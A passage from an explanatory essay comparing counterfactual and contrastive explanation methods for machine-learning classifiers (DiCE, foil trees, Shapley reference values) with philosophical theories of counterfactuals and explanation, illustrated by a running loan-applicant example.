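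The distance again divides each change in a numerical feature by that feature's spread, and counts any change of category, such as a different occupation, as 1. The penalty stops shrinking once the model clearly gives the desired output, so pushing someone's income to an extreme value doesn't reduce it further.

DiCE measures diversity by building a matrix with an entry for each pair of changed inputs, equal to 1 / (1 + the distance between them), and taking the matrix's determinant. For two inputs at distance D, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if the inputs are identical and approaches 1 as D grows.

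In Ana's example, suppose the spreads are 10 for income and 5 for debt. DiCE averages the distance over the features, so the option with an income of 50 is at distance 0.5 from her application and the option with a debt of 10 is at distance 1. The two options are at distance 1.5 from each other, which gives a diversity of 0.84. Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1. Without the penalty, which is the same for both options, the pair scores 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.84, or about −0.47. Returning the income option twice would score 0.5 × 0.5 − 0, or 0.25. DiCE minimizes this score, so it favors returning both options.

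This is an improvement, because Ana can see that things other than income would also have changed the decision. But it doesn't help with her question about Ben, because she can't tell from the list that only income matters there.

DiCE gives the asker more control than the earlier method did. She can rule out changes to certain features or limit their values to a range, for example by capping her income at 45. After the search, the program also undoes any small changes to numerical features that aren't needed for the new decision.

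The features still vary independently, and Mothilal and colleagues measured how often this produces unrealistic changes. In census data on who earns more than $50,000, nearly 80% of the changed inputs altered the person's education. Over a third of those were infeasible, mostly because they gave someone a higher degree without making them older. For people who already had advanced degrees, up to half of the suggestions replaced the degree with a lower one.

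Their remedy is a filter that lets a user state rules, for example that gaining a degree takes time, and discards any answer that breaks them. The filter removes impossible answers, but it doesn't identify which of the remaining ones describes the difference that mattered. Other suggestions were feasible but dubious, such as getting married to earn more. That suggestion correctly described the model, which had probably picked up a correlation in the data, but it would be poor career advice.

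The original method assumes that the model has only two possible outputs, so the foil is the other one. The model Ana's lender uses has three (refusal, review and approval), so the lender would have to merge review with one of the other two before using the method. Merging review with refusal would produce the answer Ana wants, but merging it with approval would again give the income of 45, which only gets her a review.

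Mothilal and colleagues also tested how much the examples reveal about the model. In place of a person, they used a simple program that guesses the model's decision on a new case from the most similar example it has seen. They compared it with LIME, which approximates a model by a straight line near one case. On the census data, with four changed inputs to learn from, the program scored 0.44 out of 1 at identifying nearby cases with the desired output, and LIME scored 0.19. This suggests that the examples carry information about where the decision changes, but nobody in this test had asked a question with a foil.

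### DiCE in current software

People still use DiCE. Its download statistics page, pepy.tech's *dice-ml*, lists a July 2025 release and more than 25,000 downloads in a month, although automated systems account for some of these. Microsoft includes DiCE in the Responsible AI dashboard of its Azure cloud service and gives the example of Taylor, a loan applicant who would have been approved with $10,000 more in annual income and two fewer credit cards. The project's home page, Microsoft Research's *DiCE* (2019), now says that the research has ended, but the code remains open source.

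By default, DiCE also uses Wachter's weighting, dividing the change in each feature by that feature's spread, and takes the "opposite" class as the foil. Another library, described in COLA's *Counterfactual Explainers*, wraps DiCE and also generates changed inputs for the opposite class. DiCE's *Advanced options to customize Counterfactual Explanations* describes the weights as a measure of how hard each feature is to change, and offers the spread as one way to estimate this. The spread seems a doubtful estimate, because incomes may vary widely across a country even if individuals cannot raise their own.

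The software can search in three ways, and DiCE's *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model* shows how much the choice matters. Its example is a 27-year-old blue-collar worker whom the model places in the lower income group. Random search first suggested being 39 with a professional degree, or 85 with an associate degree. These suggestions depend on the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices. With a different seed, the search suggested an associate degree and an age of 61, 67, 72 or 87.

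Another of DiCE's searches looks through the training data for the most similar people with the desired output. For the same worker it returned, among others, a 28-year-old who had an associate degree and was married. This is the closest that DiCE comes to meeting Lipton's condition, because it supplies an actual second case, like Ben, instead of an imaginary applicant. It still lists every difference between the two people, whether or not the difference affected the model's output. The search can also fail to find anyone, as it did for the 27-year-old when the demonstration limited it to people aged 30 to 50 who worked 40 to 60 hours a week.

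### What is present and what is absent

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presents the Contrastive Explanation Method, which aims to give explanations of the form "the model puts this input in class y because these features are present and those are absent". The paper uses two terms from medicine and criminology. A pertinent positive is something whose presence is enough to justify the classification, and a pertinent negative is something that must be absent for the classification to hold. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia. If the patient has no sputum or chills, a doctor will probably diagnose flu, so sputum and chills are the pertinent negatives.

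To find a pertinent negative, the program adds something, δ, to the original input x₀ and minimises the following:

c · L(x₀, δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

L compares the model's score for the original class with its highest score for any other class, and reaches its minimum when some other class is ahead by a chosen margin. The next two terms keep the addition small and limit it to a few features. AE is an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress and rebuild typical examples. It rebuilds unusual inputs badly, so the last term steers the search away from unrealistic ones. Dhurandhar and colleagues drop this term when they have no good autoencoder. The constants c, β and γ weight the terms.

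To find a pertinent positive, the program keeps as little of the original input as it can while the model, given only that part, still predicts the same class.

In the formula for L, "any other class" means that the algorithm picks the foil. Dhurandhar and colleagues give an example from a company that sorts invoices into low, medium and high risk. One medium-risk invoice came from a registered vendor but involved a risky type of goods. The method found that it would take a smaller change to make the invoice high-risk than low-risk, so it reported that the vendor was absent from the lists of forbidden parties. That explains why the invoice wasn't high-risk, but it wouldn't help a clerk who wanted to know why it wasn't low-risk. Dhurandhar and colleagues consider this automatic choice an advantage, because the program finds the crispest explanation by itself.

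Applied to Ana, the method would stop at review, because the smallest addition that changes the decision is 5 more in income. Owing less could never appear as a pertinent negative, because the method only allows additions. If "absent" means zero, an empty application has a score of 0 and the lender refuses it, so no part of Ana's application is needed for a refusal and the pertinent positive is empty. Someone has to decide what counts as absent. For a white digit on a black background, absent means black, but the choice is much less obvious for income and debt.

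Dhurandhar and colleagues had experts judge the explanations of 45 invoices. The experts accepted the pertinent negatives in 94.7% of cases and the pertinent positives in 90.3%, compared with 86.6% for the features that LIME marked as favourable. These are good results, but the experts judged whether an explanation suited the classification without having named a foil for it to address.

In one respect, pertinent negatives are closer than Wachter's changed inputs to what philosophers want. The absence of chills is a fact about the actual patient, and it favours flu over pneumonia. The computation, however, is much the same, and "adding this would change the class" is simply reworded as "the class is y because this is absent". *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual explanation, and uses existing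 counterfactual methods to find pertinent negatives faster. This helps explain why the Alan Turing Institute could file the method under "Counterfactual".

### Subtracting one set of rules from another

Foil trees start from the complaint that Dhurandhar's method moves to an arbitrary other class. In van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, the user can name the foil first. The method then builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the features that ends in a classification. Each end point is a leaf. The procedure has eight steps:

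1. Take the model's output as the fact.
2. Take the foil from the user's question, or use the model's second most likely class.
3. Collect or generate examples, and label them with the model's outputs.
4. Train a tree to separate the foil from all other classes, giving more weight to examples that resemble the case.
5. Find the leaf where the case ends up.
6. Find the nearest leaf that stands for the foil, counting the questions in between.
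7. Remove the conditions that the two leaves share, and merge any that concern the same feature.
8. Put what remains into words.

Suppose Ana names approval as the foil, and the tree first tests whether an applicant owes 20 or less, then whether she earns 50 or more. Ana's leaf is for applicants who pass the first test but fail the second, and the approval leaf is for those who pass both. Step 7 removes the debt condition because the leaves share it, so the explanation is that Ana would need to earn at least 50. This resembles Lipton's view that a foil holds fixed whatever it has in common with the fact.

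But the tree determines what they have in common. If it tested first whether she earns 40 or more and then whether she owes 10 or less, the condition on income would drop out, and the explanation would be her debt. Both trees classify Ana correctly, and both are wrong about some of her neighbours. The first tree would turn down an applicant who earns 45 and owes 10, whom the lender would approve. Since the explanation describes the tree and not the model, it loses some faithfulness to the model.

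Van der Waa and colleagues tested the method on four types of model and three standard datasets, about irises, diabetes and heart disease. On average, the explanations had 1.33 conditions, and the trees scored 0.93 out of 1 for agreement with the models. But for three of the four diabetes models, the method sometimes found no difference between fact and foil.

In all these tests the foil was the second most likely class, but van der Waa and colleagues admit that users might have a different contrast in mind. The tests therefore show that the trees are short and fairly accurate, but they don't measure how well the trees answer questions that users actually ask.

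The fact also plays a smaller part than the name "contrastive" suggests. The tree in step 4 separates the foil from every other outcome, so the explanation of why the lender refused Ana rather than approving her comes from a tree that puts refusal and review in the same class. This causes no problem here, because anyone below 30 misses approval. But the method explains why the outcome was not the foil, and the fact affects the explanation only through the leaf where the case lands.

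### Ana measured against Ben

Merrick and Taly's method is the only one of the five that can take Ben as its starting point. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the participants. Explanation tools treat the features as the participants and the model's output as the proceeds, so each feature gets a number for its contribution.

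To calculate a feature's contribution, a program has to compare the model's output with and without that feature. A model usually can't run with a feature missing, so the program substitutes a value from somewhere else. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) show that several popular tools differ mainly in where they get this value, and that the choice can change the results a great deal. They propose that the person asking for the explanation should deliberately choose one or more reference cases as the source. The contributions then account for the difference between the output for the case being explained and the output for the references.

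For a single reference r, the value of a set S of features is

v(S) = f(the case's values for S, and r's values for everything else) − f(r)

The program starts with the reference and switches its features to the case's values one at a time, recording how much the output changes at each step. It then averages the change for each feature over all possible orders of switching.

With Ben as the reference, the score starts at 35. Switching his income of 55 to Ana's 40 lowers the score by 15, so income gets −15. They owe the same amount, so switching his debt to hers changes nothing and debt gets 0. Lipton's difference condition gives the same answer.

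Carla, who earns 65, owes 30 and also has a score of 35, is a harder test case. Compared with her, Ana gets −25 for income and +10 for debt. The plus sign shows that Ana's smaller debt counted in her favour. Lipton left open how to treat such differences, and giving them the opposite sign is a neat way to do it. If the program explains the decision instead of the score, with approval as 1 and anything else as 0, the numbers become −1 for income and 0 for debt, because Carla would have got her loan with either debt. The plus sign is then lost. Someone therefore also has to choose which output to explain, since "why is my score lower than Carla's?" is a slightly different question from "why did the lender approve her and not me?"

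When there is a group of references, the program averages the results. In one case study, Merrick and Taly explained why a model gave a high-income borrower a default risk of 0.28, high enough for rejection. When she was compared with all applicants, her credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00 after rounding. When she was compared only with accepted applicants, they contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, so the narrower comparison revealed three reasons that the general one had hidden. The number of recently opened accounts contributed most in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11.

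Averages can also hide large contributions that cancel out. In a model of bicycle hire, the hour of the day contributed only 3 rentals on average to a prediction of 210, but it was the largest contributor in over 60% of the individual comparisons. The average was small because the hour raised the prediction relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others. Merrick and Taly recommend checking the spread of the results, or grouping references that produce similar results.

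Borrowing values carelessly can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. Merrick and Taly imagine a removal firm whose software recommends every man and no women. In their data, all the good lifters are men. One version of SHAP, a popular Shapley-based tool, gave equal credit to being male and to being a good lifter, because it filled in missing values using the correlation between them. Their own method always gives zero credit to a feature the model doesn't use.

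Merrick and Taly's advice on choosing references is sensible but informal. To explain why a student got a B+, they would compare the work with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with the whole class. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) also considers how to read Shapley values as contrastive statements, and notes that it is unclear how to evaluate an explanation that serves no specific task. Another drawback of Merrick and Taly's method is that it gives every feature a number without selecting any, so Ana would get hundreds of numbers from a model with hundreds of features.

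### The tools against the four requirements

The tools do best on comparability. All of them compare outputs of a single model, so they automatically meet Barnes's requirement of one type of causal process. Lipton asks for more. As *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* quotes him, the fact and foil should have "a largely similar history, against which the differences stand out". A search for the smallest change roughly meets this requirement, since the changed input shares nearly everything with the original. But a similar background only makes differences visible, and most of the tools then choose among them by distance, chance or the shape of a tree.

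| Method | Specified foil | Cited difference | Relevance to the asker | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's nearest changed input | Met: the user sets a target output | Not met: gives a sufficient change, chosen by the data's spread | Possible if someone adapts the distance | Largely met, though the changed person may be unrealistic |
| DiCE | Partly met: the opposite class by default | Not met: gives several sufficient changes without saying which mattered | Partly met: the user can restrict features and ranges | Largely met; one search returns real people |
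| Contrastive Explanation Method | Not met: the algorithm picks the nearest class | Partly met: cites actual presences and absences | Not met: the asker has no say | Largely met, especially with an autoencoder |
| Foil trees | Met if the user names the foil; the tests used the runner-up class | Partly met: removes shared conditions, but in a tree that imitates the model | Partly met, through the choice of foil | Largely met: uses similar examples and the nearest foil leaf |
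| Reference-group Shapley values | Met: the user chooses the reference cases | Met for a single reference such as Ben; averages can hide differences | Partly met, through the choice of references | Depends on which references the user chooses |

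## Whether the tools' counterfactuals are the ones philosophers analyse

Each changed input corresponds to a counterfactual, such as "if Ana had earned 50, the lender would have approved her". Ana could read this as a claim about the classifier or about her life, and one claim can be true while the other is false. Wachter and colleagues describe the ideal changed input as the "closest possible world", which suggests that their method produces counterfactuals in the philosophers' sense, but it does so only sometimes.

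### When a counterfactual is true

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis judge counterfactuals by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. For Stalnaker, "if A had been true, B would have been true" holds when B is true in the world most similar to ours among those where A is true. He assumes that there is exactly one such world. Lewis doesn't. In his version, the counterfactual holds when some world where A and B are both true is closer to ours than any world where A is true and B is false. (It also holds, trivially, when A is impossible.)

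Lewis's and Stalnaker's versions differ over ties. Suppose two worlds tie as the closest in which Ana scored 30, and she earns 50 in one and owes 10 in the other. For Lewis, "if Ana had scored 30, she would have earned 50" and "if Ana had scored 30, she would have owed 10" are both false. Stalnaker treats both as indeterminate. A program that finds two changed inputs at the same distance and prints only one breaks the tie arbitrarily.

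The computer scientist Judea Pearl replaces the comparison of worlds with a calculation in a structural causal model. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, set out his three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the background conditions, which are the causes that the model leaves unexplained, from what we know about the actual case.
2. Action: intervene on the variable we are supposing to be different, replacing its equation with the new value.
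3. Prediction: recompute everything else, keeping the background conditions from step 1.

James Woodward also relies on interventions, but his account concerns what it takes to explain something. As White and Garcez (2021) summarise it in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, an intervention on X must affect the outcome Y only through X. To explain why Y has its actual value, we need the actual value of X and an at least approximately true generalisation that relates X to Y. The generalisation must give the right value of Y for the actual X and correctly give a different value of Y under at least one intervention on X. Such an explanation lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

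So a counterfactual can be true by the standards of Lewis, Stalnaker and Pearl and still fall short of an explanation by Woodward's.

### Ana's file and Ana's life

When a tool raises Ana's income to 50, it edits her file and leaves her debt at 20. If her income actually rose, her debt might change too. Suppose people who earn more take out bigger mortgages, so that a person's debt is half her income, plus or minus a personal amount.

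We can use Pearl's steps to work out what would happen to Ana. Her debt of 20 is half her income of 40, so her personal amount is 0. If we then set her income to 50, her debt rises to 25, her score is 25, and the lender sends her application to review. To get approval she would have to earn 60, because she would then owe 30 and score 30.

| Change | In the file, where nothing else moves | In Ana's life, where debt follows income |
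|---|---|---|
| Income of 50 | Debt 20, score 30, approved | Debt 25, score 25, review |
| Income of 60 | Debt 20, score 40, approved | Debt 30, score 30, approved |
| Debt of 10 | Income 40, score 30, approved | Income 40, score 30, approved |

Paying off debt works in both columns because, in this causal model, income affects debt but debt does not affect income. Karimi and colleagues prove more broadly that a person who changes only the features that differ in the nearest changed input can in general count on ending up with that input only if those features have no effects on others. They consider it unrealistic to expect all the features in a model to be independent.

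Ignoring such effects can also make the advice too demanding. In one of their examples, a person earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, and the lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance reaches $225,000. If only one number changes, the person needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, and the two increases together are enough for approval.

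Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the action that takes the least effort, rather than the nearest input, and use Pearl's steps to calculate its effects. They tested this on 50 people in a German credit dataset whom a model had classed as risky. Acting on the nearest changed input took 39% more effort on average than acting on their recommendations when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. One 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years under the older approach, but under theirs he could apply after a year for $800 less credit. These figures show how large the problem could be, but they are a weak test of the solution, because Karimi and colleagues used the same causal model and measure of effort to produce their recommendations and to score both sets. They prove that on those terms their method can never do worse.

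It also needs a causal model that is at least roughly right, and White and Garcez point out that such a model is usually unavailable. The kind of action matters too. Someone who borrows money from family to raise a bank balance will presumably go on saving from each salary, so the loan adds to the balance without replacing the rule that normally determines it. A person may also be unable to change some features directly, such as a credit score, but other things she does will change them. A tool that holds those features fixed will get her future file wrong.

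Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, make a similar complaint without needing a full causal model. They consider a lender that counts both income and time in the current job. An applicant who learns that she should earn more may move to a better-paid job, which sets her time in the job back to zero, and the lender may refuse her again. If she waits for a raise instead, both go up, and she needs a smaller increase in income than the one in the explanation. She may not know that the lender counts time in the job, because the explanation did not need to include it.

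Ana's comparison with Ben also changes once debt follows income. Only income separates them in the lender's formula, so "He earns more than you" fully explains why the classifier treated the two files differently. But if Ana had earned Ben's income of 55, she would have owed 27.5 and gone to review instead of getting his result. Ben owes 20, 7.5 less than half his income, so he borrows less than people on his income usually do.

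### The reply that the claim is about the model

The tools' defenders can reply that the counterfactuals were never meant to describe Ana's life. Wachter and colleagues based their definition on a condition from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, roughly that someone who knows a thing would not believe it if it were false. They treat a model's output as its "belief" and note that a statement about what would change the belief "need not reflect reality". White and Garcez object that Wachter and colleagues never argue for turning this condition into a form of explanation, but they agree that an input's features cause the model's prediction.

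On this view the classifier is a small causal system, and the tool's counterfactual is only about that system. "If the file had stated an income of 50 and a debt of 20, the classifier would have approved it" is then true regardless of how people borrow. In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) accepts that, given a way of measuring distance, the tools correctly identify the smallest changes that lead to a different output, although they do not make the model transparent.

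Such claims can be checked by running the classifier again. Most causal research lacks this advantage, since a medical researcher can never observe how a treated patient would have done without the treatment. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, offer one formal definition for counterfactuals in both causal inference and explainable AI. They conclude that the two fields share the core idea of what would have happened under different circumstances, but generate, use and evaluate counterfactuals differently. Likewise, in Ana's case, both columns of the table rest on changing something and working out the result, but they apply this idea to different systems.

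Some philosophers doubt that the model is a causal system. *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* (Buijsman 2026) argues that a model is an abstract object, like software. Causes operate in the computer that runs it, but the model itself is a function, and its input doesn't cause its output any more than 40 minus 20 causes 20. Buijsman still keeps most of Woodward's framework. The output depends on the input, and we can ask what a different input would have produced. Three of Woodward's four conditions on interventions carry over fairly directly once we replace "cause" with "depend", and the other holds if we make sure that a change to one part of the system isn't linked to changes elsewhere.

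For Ana, it matters little whether her income caused the output or mathematically determined it. The reply succeeds either way, but only for a claim about her file. "If you had earned 50, we would have approved you" is a different claim, and it is false if debt rises with income. Karimi and colleagues suggest calling the existing tools contrastive instead of counterfactual, because the tools do no causal reasoning about the world. That would hardly help, since philosophers have strict requirements for "contrastive" too.

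### Working backwards from the decision

On another reading of counterfactuals, the causes of a changed variable may change too. A backtracking counterfactual, unlike an intervention, keeps all the causal laws in force and traces the change back to different background conditions. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) formalises this reading and allows several answers to the same question. If Ana had owed 10, she might have borrowed 10 less than usual on the same income, in which case the lender would have approved her. Or she might have borrowed as usual on an income of 20, in which case her score would have been 10 and the lender would have refused her. According to the paper, the result may or may not agree with that of an intervention.

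The search for a changed input resembles backtracking. The program keeps the classifier's rule, starts from a different decision, and works back to an input that would have led to it. This reading also makes sense of the applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 20. If debt follows income, she earns 10 more than Ana and borrows 5 less than is usual for that income, and such people exist. But "if you had earned 50" mentions only one of those two changes.

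*Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) develops the idea into an explanation method. The method traces a difference back to changes, ideally small, in the background variables, so that the changed case still obeys the causal laws. For Ana, such a method would have to include her borrowing habits in the explanation.

People seem to backtrack naturally. *One counterfactual does not make an explanation* (Butz, Hommersom and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments by Lance Rips and Brian Edwards about simple machines in which component A makes component B operate. People tended to answer no when asked whether A operated if B didn't, but yes when asked whether A would operate if someone prevented B from operating. So a small change in wording can move people from one reading to the other, and an explanation that begins "if you had earned 50" doesn't show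 which reading its author intended.

Backtracking seems reasonable for diagnosis, when Ana wants to know what sort of applicant the lender would have approved. It is less useful when she is deciding what to do next, because changing her income wouldn't change her background conditions.

Tools that look for the nearest input with a given output can also blur the direction of explanation. Ana's income helps to explain the lender's decision, but not the other way round. Yet, as Buijsman observes, these tools supply true counterfactuals in both directions: "if she had earned 50, the lender would have approved her" and "if the lender had approved her, she would have earned 50". Buijsman uses the order of execution to determine the direction. A computer running the model must have the input before it can calculate the output, and changing the output afterwards doesn't change the input.

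### Closeness and distance

Lewis starts from a supposition, such as an income of 50, and uses closeness to settle what else would have been true, whereas the tools use distance to choose the supposition itself. Either an income of 50 or a debt of 10 would have got Ana's file approved, and Lewis's truth conditions don't determine which counterfactual is better to give her.

We could instead apply Lewis's account to the supposition that the lender approved her, and look for the closest world where that happens. That world would probably differ from the tool's answer. Lewis worked out his ranking of worlds in response to Kit Fine, who objected that "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" seems true, even though a world where the wire fails and no war follows is much more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied in 1979 that overall resemblance is the wrong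 standard. It matters most that a world avoids large, widespread breaches of the laws of nature, next that it matches ours exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and then that it avoids small breaches. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing.

The tools measure approximate similarity between two lists of numbers. By Lewis's ranking, the closest world where the lender approves Ana is probably one where everything happens as it did until the day of the decision, when the computer makes an error. In that world she still earns 40 and owes 20. Citing such an error would be useless as an explanation of her refusal, so a different measure is justified, but Lewis's ranking doesn't support the one the tools use.

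Other rankings are possible. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) notes that Lewis-style models can allow backtracking when finding the closest state, and that one can move smoothly from allowing it to forbidding it by fixing a suitable set of variables. An explanation tool fixes the classifier, so the change has to come from the inputs. This choice is sensible, but a philosopher would want the tool's makers to state it.

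Adversarial examples, the barely visible changes that fool image classifiers, show how little the numerical test requires. A change that makes a classifier label a photograph of a cat as a dog passes the test because it is tiny by the chosen measure and alters the output. The counterfactual is also true: if the pixels had had those values, the label would have been "dog". But someone who asks why the label was "cat" rather than "dog" is probably imagining a photograph of a dog. On Lewis's ranking, the closest world where the photographer took one is a world where a dog stood in front of the camera. Most of the pixels in that photograph would differ from the original's, so a tool would place it much further away than the altered photograph of the cat.

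The scale is not neutral either. It depends on other applicants' data, so two lenders could explain the same refusal differently. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2023) compares ten counterfactual methods, which can explain the same decision by the same model in different ways, and treats such differences as an ethical problem as well as a technical one. Barocas and colleagues would prefer a measure based on how much money, effort or time a change takes. But these amounts vary from person to person, and a lender could learn them only by prying into its applicants' lives.

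### What one changed input leaves out

Even a true and well-chosen counterfactual may explain very little. White and Garcez give the case of Mr Jones, a 45-year-old graduate who earns $32,000. The bank declines his loan application, and a tool reports that he would have succeeded with $35,000. Perhaps changes in his salary have no effect on the bank's decision until it reaches exactly $35,000, or perhaps $34,000 would be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. The counterfactual is consistent with both possibilities. It doesn't show how important each cause is, how the output varies with each cause, or how the causes interact. White and Garcez illustrate this limitation by imagining physicists who listed such cases but never looked for the equations.

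Their requirement comes directly from Woodward, whose manipulationist account Buijsman has adapted into a definition of explanation for machine learning. In his definition, an explanation of an output is a generalisation that matches the model, within a chosen margin of error, for the actual input and for at least one other input that gets a different output. For Ana, "the lender refuses anyone whose income minus debt is below 25, and approves anyone at 30 or more" would qualify. "With an income of 50, you would have been approved" would not, because it doesn't state a general rule.

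A defender might reply that the classifier itself is the rule, and that people can infer the relevant part of it. Most people who hear that an income of 50 would have been enough will conclude that higher incomes help. Buijsman accepts that a counterfactual can seem explanatory for this reason, but doubts that people will always infer the right rule. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that favours people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more. An applicant who learns that she needs two years might reasonably stay for six, and do worse.

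White and Garcez's remedy is a program called CLEAR, which makes many altered copies of an input, runs them through the model, and fits an equation to the results. It also finds changed inputs and compares the equation's predictions for them with the model's outputs. In one example from census data, a neural network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning over $50,000. Changing the person's marital status to married raised the network's output to 0.57, while CLEAR's equation predicted 0.61. CLEAR reports this 0.04 error with the explanation, so the reader can see how far to trust the equation.

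The obvious drawback is that an accurate equation may contain terms a bank customer can't follow. White and Garcez answer that a data scientist may want the full equation and a customer only the features that mattered most. But a customer who gets only a list of features no longer has the generalisation that was supposed to explain the decision. In Ana's case the whole rule fits in a sentence, so the only good reason to withhold it from her is the lender's wish to keep it secret. With hundreds of features, she may learn more from several changed inputs than from an equation.

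### A second obstacle out of sight

An explanation can also fail by citing a real obstacle when a second one would have led to the same outcome. *The Philosophy of X in XAI* (McDonnell 2023) describes a system that rejects a loan applicant, where the explanation given is that the applicant's employment contract is too short. But the system has learned from biased data and would have rejected the applicant anyway because of their ethnicity. McDonnell compares this with a well-known puzzle about causation, in which Billy and Suzy both throw rocks at a window. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the window, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later if she hadn't thrown.

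McDonnell recommends asking why the system rejected the applicant rather than accepting them. The short contract can't be the whole answer, because the system would still have rejected the applicant with a longer one. Woodward's approach leads to the same conclusion, because to be accepted the applicant would have to change both their contract and, absurdly, their ethnicity.

Searching for changed inputs would expose the bias in this case. The search can't stop until the model approves someone, so it would have to alter both the contract and the ethnicity. A method that looks for something sufficient for rejection is more likely to give the misleading answer. For example, the Contrastive Explanation Method's search for a pertinent positive could return the short contract alone.

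However, a programmer who wants useful advice will often forbid changes to ethnicity. In McDonnell's case the search would then find nothing, but in a slightly different case it would find a way around the bias. Suppose a lender takes 10 points off the score of everyone in one ethnic group, and refuses a member of that group who would otherwise just have passed. A higher income could make up for the deduction, so the tool would recommend one. Barocas and colleagues specifically warn that this result could persuade people that the outcome depended on things they controlled when it depended largely on race.

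### A foil in the question and no difference in the answer

Miller complains that most systems in this area take a contrastive question but don't return the difference between fact and foil. This may seem unfair to the tools. If Ana asks why the lender refused her rather than approving her, and a program returns an applicant with an income of 50, she can subtract her own income to find the difference of 10.

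But she could equally have been shown the applicant with a debt of 10 in answer to the same question, and then the difference would have been 10 in debt. She was not approved because her income exceeds her debt by 20 and approval requires 30. Comparing her file with another applicant's gives her one way to close that gap, but doesn't tell her this reason.

An older method from American credit law comes closer to returning a difference. The law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and an official interpretation from 1985 suggests two ways to find them. One is to take the applicants who only just passed, average their scores on each factor, and report where the refused applicant fell furthest below. Suppose those people earn 52 and owe 21 on average. Ana earns 12 less and owes 1 less, so her income is the principal reason. Like her question about Ben, this method compares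 her with people who really got loans. Barocas and colleagues say it is unclear whether lenders use this method, and the notices sent to applicants can be as vague as "length of residence".

They add that the two kinds of explanation have different purposes. A principal reason identifies what counted against Ana, even if she can do nothing about it. A changed input shows her an easy way to get a different result, but it may leave out the factor that counted most.

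### Causes and reasons

Even a tool that did return the difference might not give Ana a reason in the sense that people have reasons for what they do. In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) considers two families of views about such reasons. On the first, a reason explanation reports the states that moved someone to decide, and it is unclear how a model's internal states could support the attitudes this involves. On the second, a reason explanation shows the decision in a good light from the decider's point of view, so the decider must have recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff argues that models meet neither set of conditions, and that what the tools offer is better described as causal explanation. Talk of reasons could make people expect too much of a model and rely on it too heavily.

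In the talk *Explainable AI and the philosophy of reasons*, Logins (2025) explored whether a shift from causes to reasons could improve explanation tools. Páez argues that "explainability", as researchers now use the word, bears little resemblance to scientific explanation.

Graff seems right about the classifier, which subtracts debt from income and has no view about lending. But the people who run the lender presumably had reasons for adopting the formula, such as a record of defaults among borrowers with little left over. If Ana wants to know whether it was fair to refuse her, those reasons matter more than anything a search over inputs could find.

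### What contesting and changing a decision require

Wachter and colleagues wanted to help people understand decisions about them, contest those decisions and get different ones in future, not to satisfy philosophers of explanation. These aims may not need a full explanation. Ana could challenge a mistyped income, for example, without knowing the formula. According to a summary by the research group MINT, *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, the philosophers Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg go further and argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

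Some evidence suggests that people value advice they can use. Butz and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of counterfactuals about heartburn, car accidents and loans. One counterfactual in each pair changed a direct cause, such as stomach acid, and the other changed something earlier in the causal chain that seemed easier to act on, such as eating a banana. In the 49 valid questionnaires, people preferred the more actionable answer 64% of the time. For loans the figure was 57%, which was not statistically significant. The study measured which answers people found more useful, so it supports the practical defence but doesn't show that those answers explain more.

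The defence is weaker for some kinds of challenge to a decision. To challenge a refusal as discriminatory, an applicant needs to know whether ethnicity played any part, and the nearest changed input may leave ethnicity out. Features that no one can change are useless as advice but may be the ones an applicant needs to raise in court. Menis Mastromichalakis and Stamou (2025) argue more generally that different users' needs from a counterfactual explanation can directly conflict. *Beware of “Explanations” of AI* (2025) warns that current explanations may create an illusion of accountability and leave the true reasons for decisions without proper scrutiny.

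Wachter and colleagues propose, as Barocas and colleagues report it, that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise. If Ana makes the recommended changes, the lender must approve her, even if it has since replaced its model. If she mainly wants the loan, she could then rely on the statement whether or not it explained anything. But the promise would have to cover the income and debt she actually ends up with. If the lender promised approval at an income of 50 and a debt of 20, and she came back with 50 and 25, it could send her to review without breaking its promise.

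## Literature reviews: how many tools build on a theory

The five tools examined so far date from 2017 to 2019 and may not be typical. Broader surveys can show how often the makers of such tools draw on a theory of explanation. In *A Survey of Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Methods*, which Stepin's thesis reprints, Stepin, Alonso and colleagues (2021) examined this question. They reviewed 52 tools and found only three whose makers had turned an existing theory into a working definition of their own. This result depends on what the reviewers counted as using a theory.

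### How the reviewers chose their papers

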